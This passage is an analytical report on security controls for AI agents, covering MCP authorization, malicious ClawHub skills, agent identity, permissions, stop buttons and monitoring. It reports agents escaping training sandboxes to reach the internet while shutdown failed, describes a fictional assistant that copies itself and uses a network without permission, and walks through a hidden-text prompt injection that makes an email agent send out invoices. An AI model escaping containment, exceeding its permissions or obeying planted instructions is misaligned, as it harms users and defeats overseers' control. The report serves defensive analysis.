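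This is a good reason for leaving out a login, but it applies only to Anthropic's own app. The specification already described a way to connect over the web, so any developer could build a remote server from the first day. The Model Context Protocol changelog for March 2025 lists that earlier method as replaced.

Local servers can also be unsafe. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that a local server runs under the user's identity and inherits access to their files. A malicious one can do as much damage as an old Firefox extension. A sandbox could stop it, but a login would not, because the user installed the server deliberately.

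### What each version prevents

The second version of the specification added authorization through OAuth on 26 March 2025, 121 days after the launch. A remote server could now refuse requests that lacked a token approved by the user.

The new version also required a precaution called PKCE. The application generates a one-time secret at the start of the login and sends only a scrambled form of it. It must send the original when it collects the token, so a thief who intercepts the temporary code on its way back cannot use it. Applications on people's own computers need this because a permanent secret stored in them cannot be kept hidden, as Twitter's developers found.

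The same version let servers label tools as read-only or destructive. An application can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for approval, but the server's author writes them, and they do not restrict what the tool can do.

On 18 June 2025, the third version of the Model Context Protocol required applications to state which server each token was for. If someone connects an assistant to both their company's accounts and a malicious recipe service, the service might try to obtain a token that also opens the accounts. The protocol's changelog gives this danger as the reason for the rule. Servers also have to check that a token was meant for them.

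The fourth version, on 25 November 2025, changed how applications identify themselves. Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary* explains that OAuth usually requires applications to register in advance, which was impractical for MCP because an unlimited number of applications and servers might need to connect. The March version had therefore recommended letting applications register themselves automatically. But this also let a stranger register an application under a familiar name and have users' login codes sent to their own address, the same weakness that the Google Docs worm had exploited.

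Under the new method, an application identifies itself by a web address where its developer publishes a description of it. An impostor can still copy the application's name but cannot easily publish at the real developer's address. The Model Context Protocol changelog also lists incremental consent, which lets an assistant start with, for example, permission only to read a calendar and request permission to change it when the user wants an appointment moved. Until the user grants that permission, a mistaken or hijacked assistant cannot delete appointments.

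### Control by employers and the version of July 2026

At work, this system left each employee to approve every server separately. Security staff had no common policy or record of approvals, and employees could accidentally connect a personal account to a work tool. On 18 June 2026, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that an extension to fix these problems was stable. With the extension, an administrator decides once which groups of employees may use a server, and the company's login service then connects them automatically. According to the Model Context Protocol project, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code supported the extension at that point, as did servers from Asana, Atlassian, Figma and others.

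This gives a company one place to set access and check who has it. The employee no longer sees a consent screen for each server, which saves time but removes a chance to notice something odd. An administrator's mistake can also affect the whole company at once.

The fifth version, of 28 July 2026, addressed a risk of connecting one application to many servers. In a *mix-up attack*, the user logs in at an honest service, but a malicious one tricks the application into sending it the resulting code. A service can now include its name in the login response, and the application must check that name against the one it expects before sending the code anywhere. The application also must not reuse its own login details from one service at another.

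The check does not yet prevent an entire class of these attacks, although McCaffrey (2026) wrote in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that it does. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog requires applications to check the name if it is present but only recommends that login services include it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, a future version is expected to reject responses without the name. Automatic registration also still works, but the project now advises against it and plans to remove it.

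| Control | When it was available | Lag from launch |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth-based authorization | 26 March 2025 | 121 days |
| Tokens for one server only | 18 June 2025 | Nearly 7 months |
| Identification by web address, and incremental consent | 25 November 2025 | 1 year |
| Central control by employers | 18 June 2026 | Nearly 19 months |
| Check on who issued a login response | 28 July 2026 | 20 months |
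| Authorization required on every remote server | Not by December 2026 | More than 2 years |

The first lag was even shorter for people who used only Claude. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Debuts Integrations, Expanding Claude’s Capabilities with Remote MCP Server Connection* reported that Claude began connecting to remote servers in 2025, so these users waited less than three months for authorization, if at all.

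MCP's lag of 121 days was short compared with Twitter's two and a half years. Twitter had to wait for somebody to write OAuth, whereas MCP could adopt a finished standard. The later lags are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. Tabata (2026) noted in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the July changes was a new idea and that companies had used such methods for years. The maintainers had other work to do, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap of March 2026 put deeper security work "on the horizon", outside its four priorities, though much of it arrived in July under the heading of enterprise readiness.

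A stolen token still generally works for the thief, and the Model Context Protocol project has yet to finish a method that makes an application prove the token is its own. In its August 2026 roadmap, the project acknowledged that authorization was still "built around a person approving access in a browser", which does not suit an agent working while its user is away. The project has now made agent identity a priority, and plans to release the next versions of the protocol on 30 March and 28 September 2027.

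### How many servers use it?

A control in a specification protects a server only if the server's owner adopts it. MCP itself spread very quickly. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the July version, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of growth than of the number of users.

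In May 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, published the largest survey of live servers. They used two search engines that index devices and services on the internet, found 28,715 possible addresses and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of the 7,973 that proved to be live MCP servers:

- 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in.
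- 2,312 (29%) relied on static keys, like Amazon's original ones.
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

Some servers, such as a public weather service, don't need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who found it could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

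Padilla's August 2026 study found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That group includes servers with static keys, so the gap between this result and that of Zhou and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Their matching figure is 69.55%, the sum of their first two groups. Padilla obscures this by calling the whole 91.8% "unauthenticated" in the discussion section.

Padilla also left out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error. A server that uses OAuth properly is likely to return that error to an unknown client, so the study excluded many of the best-protected servers. Only one scan recorded whether a tool needed a credential, and in that scan 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) required none. That share is lower than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but the two studies searched in different places and neither sample was random.

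In September 2026, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined servers' code instead of contacting them. Kraishan searched the files of 14,353 servers from MCP's public registry for signs of exposure, such as a line that turns off authentication or accepts connections from any network, and found them in 9.57% of the servers. Kraishan then checked a sample of 42 warnings by hand and judged 30 correct, which reduced the estimate to 6.83%.

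| Study | Servers counted | Without OAuth | Without any login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 69.55% | 40.55% |
| Padilla, audited servers | 414 live remote servers, after leaving out those that refused the first message | 91.8% | Not reported |
| Padilla, scan of 21 July | 464 live remote servers | Not reported | About 23% |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers, local and remote | Not measured | 6.83% with signs of open network access |

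Kraishan's figure is lower mainly because it measures something different. The registry includes many programs that people run on their own computers, and these count as safe from strangers if they never open a network connection. A code scan also doesn't show whether an owner has put a login in front of the server or has put a test version online by mistake. Zhou and colleagues' figure is the best of the three for remote servers, but it counts addresses, and one service can have several. When they examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, 387 were duplicates or overlapped with others.

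Many open servers may also be short-lived. Of the 464 servers Padilla found on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. A developer's weekend experiment probably endangers fewer people than a company's customer database, though it can still endanger its owner. Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server's computer without logging in.

### Flaws behind the login

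Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each implemented it, 325 in all. Some servers accepted applications that had never registered, and some issued tokens to applications that skipped PKCE. In the worst cases, an attacker could take over a user's account by persuading the user to click a link.

These 119 servers were not typical either. The researchers could test only servers that let applications register themselves, the riskiest method, and 96.6% had a flaw connected with it. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls. So the study shows that serious mistakes are common among servers open to self-registration, but not how common they are elsewhere.

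A server can also change after the user has approved it, like a browser extension that somebody sells or hijacks. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 registered servers and found that 370 had moved their web address to a different host while keeping the same name. Most had probably just changed hosting companies, but users cannot tell a move from a takeover from the registry. The registry also keeps no record of tool descriptions, so users cannot use it to check whether a harmless tool has become dangerous. Kraishan scanned the code for descriptions with hidden instructions to the model and found none, although the scan would have missed well-disguised ones.

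### Who could close the gap?

Padilla and Kraishan both blame defaults more than careless developers. Someone who follows the usual instructions for setting up a server can easily end up exposing it to the internet, and adding a login is extra work. Padilla recommends that the development kits turn on OAuth for every remote server unless the developer turns it off. Kraishan suggests that new servers accept connections only from the computer they run on until the developer changes the setting. Amazon eventually made a similar change for its storage buckets.

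New defaults would not fix servers that are already running, and MCP's maintainers cannot shut those down as Twitter shut off passwords. AI applications, however, can refuse to connect to an open server or ask the user again when a server's address changes. Directories can also set conditions for listing. Claude's directory has more than 950 servers, compared with 21,643 in the public registry, but it may account for a much larger share of use.

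## Identity, permission and stop controls on deployed agents, 2025 to 2026

MCP servers are one way to extend an AI agent. Another is a *skill*, a set of plain-language instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. A skill for sending invoices, for example, might explain where to find the hours worked and which template to fill in. The agent follows these instructions using whatever access it already has.

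OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, quickly became popular in early 2026. Users connect it to their email, calendars and messages, and can get skills from the ClawHub marketplace. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. Even the early Android Market charged developers $25.

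### The malicious skills of January 2026

Secure Blink's *OpenClaw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* reports that the first wave, of at least 14 malicious skills, appeared between 27 and 29 January. By 1 February attackers had published more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi then used his own OpenClaw agent to help check all of ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), written in the agent's voice, reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of them appeared to come from one campaign.

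Most of them worked the same way. A skill was advertised as a way to summarize videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet, but its instructions said that the user had to install another program first, which stole passwords and other files. *OpenClaw Skill Marketplace Emerges as Active Malware Vector* (Gooding, 2026) explains that the skills themselves often contained little code, so ordinary virus scanners had little to detect.

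Download counts were also an unreliable sign that a skill was safe. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a hidden back door and inflated its download count, and developers were running his commands within hours. OpenClaw later made him its lead security adviser.

Estimates of the number of malicious skills vary widely. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds, while *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, identified 49 as likely malicious.

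| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 to 2 February | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| VirusTotal, early February | 3,016 | Hundreds, including 314 from one account |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) |

The audits may have used different definitions, or some may have looked at ClawHub before it removed skills and others after. VirusTotal also found many skills that were dangerous because their authors had been careless, and these can be hard to tell from deliberate attacks. Koi sells protection against such skills, so it has an interest in a high count, although Yomtov checked every finding himself.

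VPN Central reported the highest count of malicious skills on ClawHub, 1,184 packages by 5 February, but researchers had traced all of them to 12 accounts. Google argues that verifying Android developers stops repeat offenders, and that argument seems to fit ClawHub well. Even a limit on how much a new account could publish would have slowed this campaign.

### Scanning, and what it missed

On 2 or 3 February, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report suspicious skills. On 7 February, 11 days after the first known malicious uploads, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check every skill on ClawHub.

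VirusTotal first compares the skill's digital fingerprint with those of files it has already analysed. If it has no analysis of the skill, a language model reads the whole skill and summarizes what the skill would do, such as downloading another program or opening private files. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day in case a harmless skill has become dangerous.

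In its announcement, OpenClaw warned users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". A skill can mislead an agent in plain English without containing any malware.

Unit 42 studied the ClawHub marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two, published on 17 May, delivered password-stealing software in much the same way as the January skills. One had passed ClawHub's automated audit and the other had no verdict. A third contained a file too large for many scanners to examine. Another security company had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

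The last two skills did not need malware. One was presented as an adviser on financial products and had agents recommend them through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which let the skill's operator buy in first at the lowest price.

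ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. On 1 June it announced that Nvidia would also help screen skills. The five were a small share of the marketplace's more than 10,000 skills, but Unit 42 did not estimate how many similar ones remained. The two financial skills were also harder for scanners to catch, because people often want an agent to recommend products through links.

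### OpenClaw's default permissions

A malicious skill could do less damage if the agent had fewer permissions. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found in February that OpenClaw had full access to the user's system by default. A sandbox was available, but the user had to turn it on. OpenClaw also did not ask for explicit approval before using a tool.

This resembles the position of Firefox extensions in 2004, but an agent may have access to more. The security researcher Ian Ahl pointed out that a malicious browser extension compromises one system, whereas a malicious skill may compromise every system the agent has credentials for.

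Researchers at OX Security found that common ways of uninstalling OpenClaw left sensitive data behind, and that fully revoking its access was far harder than most users realized. Someone who has connected an agent to five services may have to revoke its access at each one.

### Connecting an agent to a responsible person

A year before the attacks on ClawHub, researchers had proposed controls that would apply to agents from any company. In January 2025, when MCP still had no standard login, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compared agents to drivers. Training makes drivers safer, but a road system also needs traffic lights and speed limits. Much research on AI safety tries to improve the agents themselves, and Chan and colleagues wanted to build the equivalent of the road as well. They described three ways to establish who or what is acting:

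- *Identity binding* checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, as a number plate links a car to its owner. If agents' phone calls carried such a link, the police could trace a scam to the person who set the agent up. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could keep it and release it only when the law requires.
- *Certification* lets somebody vouch for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its owner has authorized. Others can check the certificate, and the issuer can revoke it.
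- An *agent ID* identifies one instance of an agent and links to its certificates. This matters because thousands of people may use the same model with different tools and instructions, and a website may need to block only one of those agents.

Existing login systems already identify the people behind some agents. If an agent logs in to a bank for its user, the bank knows whose account it is using, but on many other sites an account leads only to a pseudonym. Agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable login system. Attaching a name to an agent's output is not enough either, because people can remove the label.

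Chan and colleagues acknowledged that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognize them. The X.500 directory had the same problem, because it needed thousands of organizations to join. Controls that let users intervene in their own agent's actions or undo them are useful even if only one company offers them. That may help explain why, by the end of 2025, many more products had a stop button than had an identity that outsiders could check.

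### Delegation instead of impersonation

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online logins, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). The paper argued that agents should stop impersonating their users and instead carry proof of *delegation*, the authority a user has given them.

Suppose Jane asks an agent to book a hotel room. If the agent impersonates her, the hotel's records show only that Jane made the booking. With delegation, the agent presents a token that names both Jane, who gave the authority, and the agent, which is using it. The hotel can then record which agent made the booking, and can let the agent reserve rooms but not change Jane's payment details.

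OAuth already identifies the application that makes a request, but that is often not specific enough for agents. A token might show that a request came from Claude's desktop app without identifying which of the many agents running there sent it. South described a standard field in some tokens that can identify the acting party separately from the user, so part of the technology already exists.

Agents that hand work to other agents complicate this. Jane's agent might ask a second agent to compare flights and a third to check the weather. Neither needs access to her mail, so each should get only a small part of the first agent's permissions. South found no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at every step of such a chain.

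Delegation also depends on the agent using an interface that checks tokens. An agent that controls a web browser where Jane is already logged in can do whatever she can, and scopes like "reserve rooms" do not limit it.

South considered existing standards adequate for an agent that works inside one company while its user is present, because the company runs a login service that all its tools trust. The standards work less well across companies or when an agent keeps working after its user has left. Microsoft, Okta and others had begun to sell identity systems for agents, but these systems did not work well together. An agent dealing with many companies might eventually need dozens of identities.

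Five months later, the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote in response to a US government request for information that the identity systems agents depend on were "still maturing".

### The US standards project

In February 2026, researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The agency released the draft plan on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April (NIST, 2026, *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents*). NIST asked how organizations were using agents, how to identify agents and record their actions, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection.

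The first results were blog posts. On 27 August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described what the agency had learned from the comments and from people who work on agents. Companies were putting new features ahead of security, and many users were giving agents their passwords, the practice that OAuth was designed to end. Agents also used keys that never expired and were often stored in unprotected files. NIST noted that standards for narrower and shorter-lived credentials already existed, and that consumers would keep sharing passwords unless the secure method was also easy.

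On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, but these cover tokens in general. Booth (2026) continued the series on agents with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on 27 October. In August, NIST was still planning the project's formal publications and online resources.

None of this is binding on companies, but the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and the conditions buyers set.

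The government needs such a system for its own agents too. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said US agencies did not yet have a unified way to establish an AI agent's identity.

### What thirty agents offered at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best overview of finished products. It covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat assistants, five agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 systems for automating office work.

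| Documented control | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of its actions | 10 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| Signed web requests | 1 |

Four agents (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Some office systems offered only one off switch for all of a company's agents. A manager who wanted to stop one faulty agent from emailing customers might also have to stop the agents that processed orders.

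The seven agents with stable identifiers each had a published name, which they send to websites, and a published list of the internet addresses they use. Any program can copy the name, but a site can check whether the request came from one of the listed addresses. Another six agents made their traffic look like that of an ordinary person using Chrome.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests, and websites can check the signatures against a key that OpenAI has published. A signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but not who told the agent to make it, so it provides less than the identity binding that Chan and colleagues proposed.

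Some developers don't want their agents to be recognizable. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has defended ignoring some websites' restrictions on automated visitors by saying that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant". A user may reasonably want a site to accept an agent wherever it would accept the user, but the site also has reason to distinguish between a person and a program that can make hundreds of purchases an hour. Since an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, some developers will probably not have their agents do so unless websites or laws require it.

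Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and a few corrections from developers, and did not test the agents. Some agents may have had undocumented controls, and some of the documented stop buttons may not work well. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The figures are almost a year old. They exclude programs that only write code but include general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code.

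### Approval prompts

Coding agents had stronger permission controls than most other agents. Three command-line agents in the index asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing a file or running a command. Of the index's five browser agents, four asked only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying, and two, Comet and Browser Use, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started. HubSpot's agents asked for approval by default, but a company could also set them to start automatically, for example when a customer record changed, and to work without approval.

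Coding agents shipped with approval prompts, which are a nuisance in long tasks. A programmer who asks an agent to rename something throughout a large project may have to approve dozens of harmless edits. The agents' developers later offered modes with fewer prompts.

Another argument for such modes, besides convenience, was *consent fatigue*. In its August post, NIST warned that people who get too many requests click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this weakness in two-factor login by sending a victim repeated requests until the victim approves one. South expected people to face thousands of requests as agents spread. Felt's studies of Android had found that most users ignored permission lists that appeared only once per app, so people are unlikely to read prompts that appear every few minutes.

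Developers have several ways to ask less often:

- The user approves a plan before the agent starts. NIST mentioned these "flight plans" as a possible way to reduce fatigue. But an agent often discovers halfway through that it needs something else, and a plan broad enough to cover every possibility gives it more access than it needs.
- The agent sends a request to the user's phone and continues with other parts of the task while it waits. South described an existing standard for this. It avoids delays, but the number of decisions stays the same.
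- The agent works freely inside a sandbox and asks only when it needs something outside. This protects the user's other files even if the user isn't paying attention. It is less help for tasks that take place mostly outside the sandbox, such as answering email.

A company can also write an allow-list of the systems an agent may use and the actions it may take. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it still works when the agent misbehaves. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, contrasted this with instructions given to the agent, which work only if the agent follows them.

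A new agent's permissions are difficult to list because nobody knows yet what it will need. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". AWS customers had similar trouble writing narrow policies.

### Stopping an agent and watching it

A stop button ends a task but doesn't necessarily take away the agent's access. If its tokens remain valid, the agent can start again, and a thief who has copied them can keep using them. South therefore recommended deleting a retired or compromised agent's identity from every connected system, as a company should do when an employee leaves. An existing standard lets companies create and delete employees' accounts automatically across many services. An extension of that standard to agents was still an experimental draft in October 2025.

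Stopping an agent also leaves its completed actions in place. Chan and colleagues suggested *rollbacks* to undo them. A company could restore a database from before the agent changed it, and a bank might reverse a recent payment. Rollbacks don't work for an email that a stranger has already read, so some actions need approval beforehand, even if people find the prompts annoying.

Someone also has to notice when an agent needs stopping, but according to Staufer and colleagues, 12 of the 30 agents had no usage monitoring or only warned people who reached a usage limit. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, September 2026) describes a newer platform that controls a running agent's identity, authority and access, with optional monitoring by separate hardware. Companies have to choose to install it, so these controls are not the default.

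AI companies also need these controls for agents they have not yet released. In October 2026, OpenAI said it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) runs of its most capable models.

The same month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or weaken human oversight. It recommends that developers monitor agents for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, and be able to shut an agent down. After an incident, developers should strengthen the agent's containment before letting it continue, and notify the government. The ten practices are all voluntary and are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies wrote that companies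 deploying such agents might use them too.

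## Will agent oversight come before or after autonomy?

At the end of 2025, 20 of 30 prominent AI agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but only one signed its requests so that websites could check where they came from. Oversight can therefore look early or late depending on the control, so identity, permissioning, revocation and monitoring each need a separate answer, based on a fixed definition of "early".

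In the predictions below, a control counts as early if it is on by default on the day a company releases a given level of autonomy. An optional control doesn't count as early because few people may use it. Mozilla's optional kit for safer extensions, for example, reached only 12% of the most popular ones.

Autonomy also arrives in steps, each with its own release date. The first version of an email agent might draft replies and leave the user to send them. Later versions might send routine replies without asking, work through the inbox overnight, or pass some of the work to other agents. If the company introduces overnight work on 1 March and logs the agent's actions from that day, monitoring is early for that step. If the log arrives in June as an optional setting, monitoring is late, and the lag grows until the company turns the log on for everyone.

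### Three expectations

An essay published by O'Reilly describes the usual order as "capability first, governance after, panic in between". One of its examples is the move to cloud computing, which led to a cloud security industry afterwards. The author thinks agents are now in the panic phase, and that people work out the controls once the panic starts. The author discloses working for Redpanda, a software company that is building infrastructure for governing agents and would profit if readers agreed. Most of the platforms in this report did add at least one important control late, but not always after a panic. Path's users were outraged before Apple protected their contacts, whereas Amazon seems to have added separate users without any scandal.

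Haidar is more hopeful, and expects engineers to solve the technical problem of agent identity "well, and just in time". Haidar has a point if "in time" means before a system collapses, because people still bank and shop online after decades of stolen passwords. But most of the identity controls in these cases came after the first serious harm. Haidar's own account of sixty years of patching one urgent problem at a time also suggests that engineers were reacting to problems more than preparing for them.

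Companies can also build controls before they are needed, as Apple did for the iPhone and Google did for Chrome extensions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems and better sharing of information about incidents. The paper argues that contributions now could be especially valuable because work on such frameworks is at an early stage. It also warns that the gap between the adoption of AI and its security is widening. It therefore supports building controls early but does not predict that companies will do so. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that sell AI security services.

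### Do the conditions for early control hold?

Platforms mostly introduced controls early when nothing yet depended on their absence, the designers had seen a similar platform fail, one company ran the software that had to enforce the control, and the control helped the business or required little of developers.

Agent designers can learn from many failures, including hijacked extensions, stolen tokens and ClawHub's malicious skills. But OpenClaw's designers could have known about most of these before its launch, and they still gave the agent full access by default.

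The other conditions hold only in part. Many companies already rely on shared keys and on servers without a login, and each new connection like this makes a later ban harder. Controls on a new level of autonomy, such as overnight work, are easier to introduce before it exists, because nobody depends on it yet. A developer can also restrict its own agent without anyone's agreement, but it cannot make thousands of websites recognize an agent's identity. Companies will pay for a good record of what an agent did, but they are less likely to pay for frequent approval prompts. A developer may also lose customers if identifying its agent lets websites block it.

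### A prediction for each control

*Permissioning* will probably come early, at least in a coarse form. Large developers write the software that runs their agents, and most already make the agents ask for approval before some risky steps. The danger is that developers will relax these limits after release, because approval prompts slow down long tasks and a rival can advertise fewer interruptions. Open-source agents will probably apply such limits less consistently.

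Finer permissions will take longer. Companies usually give employees access according to their role, and an employee may keep it for years. The O'Reilly essay points out that an agent may need to read only three tables in a billing database for a single job. If it gets an accountant's permissions, it can open much more than that, even after the job ends. Few agents yet have the kind of access the essay recommends, which expires with the task and covers only what both the agent and its user are allowed to do. The essay compares this to an escorted visitor, who may enter only the rooms open to both visitors and the escort.

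*Identity* will be late, and it is already late for agents that work while their users are away. Such agents are on sale, but the standards for proving who sent them are unfinished. Identity is useful only if others recognize it, and some developers would prefer that websites not recognize their agents.

*Revocation* will be only partly ready at release. Most agents will have a stop button, but a reliable way to cancel every token and stop every helper will come later. Even a developer's own shutdown systems can fail. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from its sandbox. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI had already improved its security after an earlier escape, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training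 a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those improvements had proved insufficient. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that some US lawmakers were then pushing for compulsory kill switches.

*Monitoring* will often fail the strict test, since only ten of the 30 agents had a detailed record of their actions. But it should lag less than identity, because a new log doesn't break existing programs and one developer can add it alone. According to the O'Reilly essay, storing a complete record also costs very little compared with running the model. Even so, logging may still come late, as it did at AWS, where customers waited more than eleven years for an activity log that was on by default.

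### How agents differ from older platforms

Some differences should shorten the lags. Agents can reuse finished standards, which is why MCP added a login system in 121 days, while Twitter took two and a half years. AI may also make the controls easier to build. Gekker and colleagues discuss *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that software obeys a stated rule, such as a limit on how much data a computer can upload. Few engineers could use this method because it took so much work, but coding agents may make it practical. If they can also rewrite old connections to meet new rules, retrofits could become much easier than Mozilla's was.

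Agents are also harder to control because a developer can make them more capable by replacing only the model. On older platforms, a new power usually required a new interface. An app could not read contacts until the phone's maker provided a command for it, so the maker had an obvious moment to add a permission prompt, whether or not it added one. An assistant that could only summarize contracts in spring, by contrast, might negotiate them in autumn after a model change, with the same access to the same mailbox.

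A model update can make an agent more capable without changing its list of permissions. Access that was reasonable for the old model may be far too broad for the new one. Developers could ask users to approve all permissions again after a major update, but many people would click "allow" without thinking.

An agent can also do harm within its permissions because of something it reads. Hostile web pages could exploit bugs in Firefox extensions too, but developers could fix each bug once someone found it. An email agent, however, has to read messages from strangers to do its job, and some of those messages will contain instructions meant to manipulate it.

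The O'Reilly essay therefore recommends enforcing the rules in software that the agent cannot read or change, but concedes that an agent may work out the rules by trial and error. A company may also struggle to turn a rule like "personal data must not leave our systems" into something a computer can check.

Having a second agent check the first offers limited protection. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, so a message that fools one may fool the other. Haidar credits Phil Windley with another idea, which is to judge the agent's whole plan as well as each request. Reading an invoice and sending an email are both ordinary actions, but emailing the invoice to a stranger may not be.

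Agents are also hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 whose assistant offers to speed up their slow home internet. The user taps "Yes", and the assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can find out which one made the decision.

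The story is fictional, but the problem already exists on a smaller scale. If 13 agents share a key, cancelling it to stop one also stops the other 12. Separate keys prevent this, but cancelling a key cannot undo what an agent has already done.

### An email agent at three in the morning

Suppose Jane runs a small design business and lets an agent handle her email overnight. The agent can read her mail, send replies and attach files. A message arrives that looks like a question about prices. It also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the last 20 invoices to the sender, and the agent sends them.

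**Identity** works, at least for the email provider, because the agent presents a valid token that names Jane and the agent's developer. If Jane runs three agents from that developer, the token may not show which one sent the invoices. The recipient sees only Jane's address. A better token would help the investigation, but it would not have stopped the email, because the right agent was acting for the right person.

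**Permissioning** also works as designed. Jane allowed the agent to read mail and send files, and it did both. A narrower rule could limit replies to people who have written to Jane, but the attacker has just written to her. A rule that holds back any attachment to an address she has never written to would stop this attack, but it would also delay a quote to a genuine new customer until morning.

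**Revocation** comes too late for the invoices. Jane sees the message at 7 a.m. and presses stop. This ends the task, but she still has to cancel the agent's token in her email settings. If the agent asked a second agent to organize her files, she may need to stop that one separately.

Gekker and colleagues suggest letting agents take some actions tentatively and undo them if a person later refuses permission, which would help more here. Jane's agent could write drafts all night and send them only after she has checked them. But checking them would take her time, and customers would wait longer for an answer.

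**Monitoring** can show Jane what happened. A basic log records that the agent sent a message with 20 attachments at 3:02. To learn why, she needs a complete record that includes the message with the hidden text, made by software the agent cannot alter. She can't rely on the agent's own explanation, which might be plausible but wrong. But a complete record also contains all the mail the agent read, so Jane now has a second copy of it to protect. An immediate alert may not help her stop the agent, because she is asleep when it arrives.

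In this example, Jane would still lose the invoices even if all four controls were on by default. An early control passes this section's test even if it is too weak to prevent such a loss.

### Buyers and liability

Business customers may push developers to add controls sooner. According to the O'Reilly essay, technology managers say agents are clever enough to work with their data but can't be trusted with it. If such customers refuse to buy an agent without detailed logs, its developer has a strong reason to include them at launch. This pressure should help monitoring and permissioning most, because buyers can inspect both before signing a contract. It may do little for people who use a free agent at home. It also takes time. On Azure, finer permissions were the top request but still arrived more than five years after launch.

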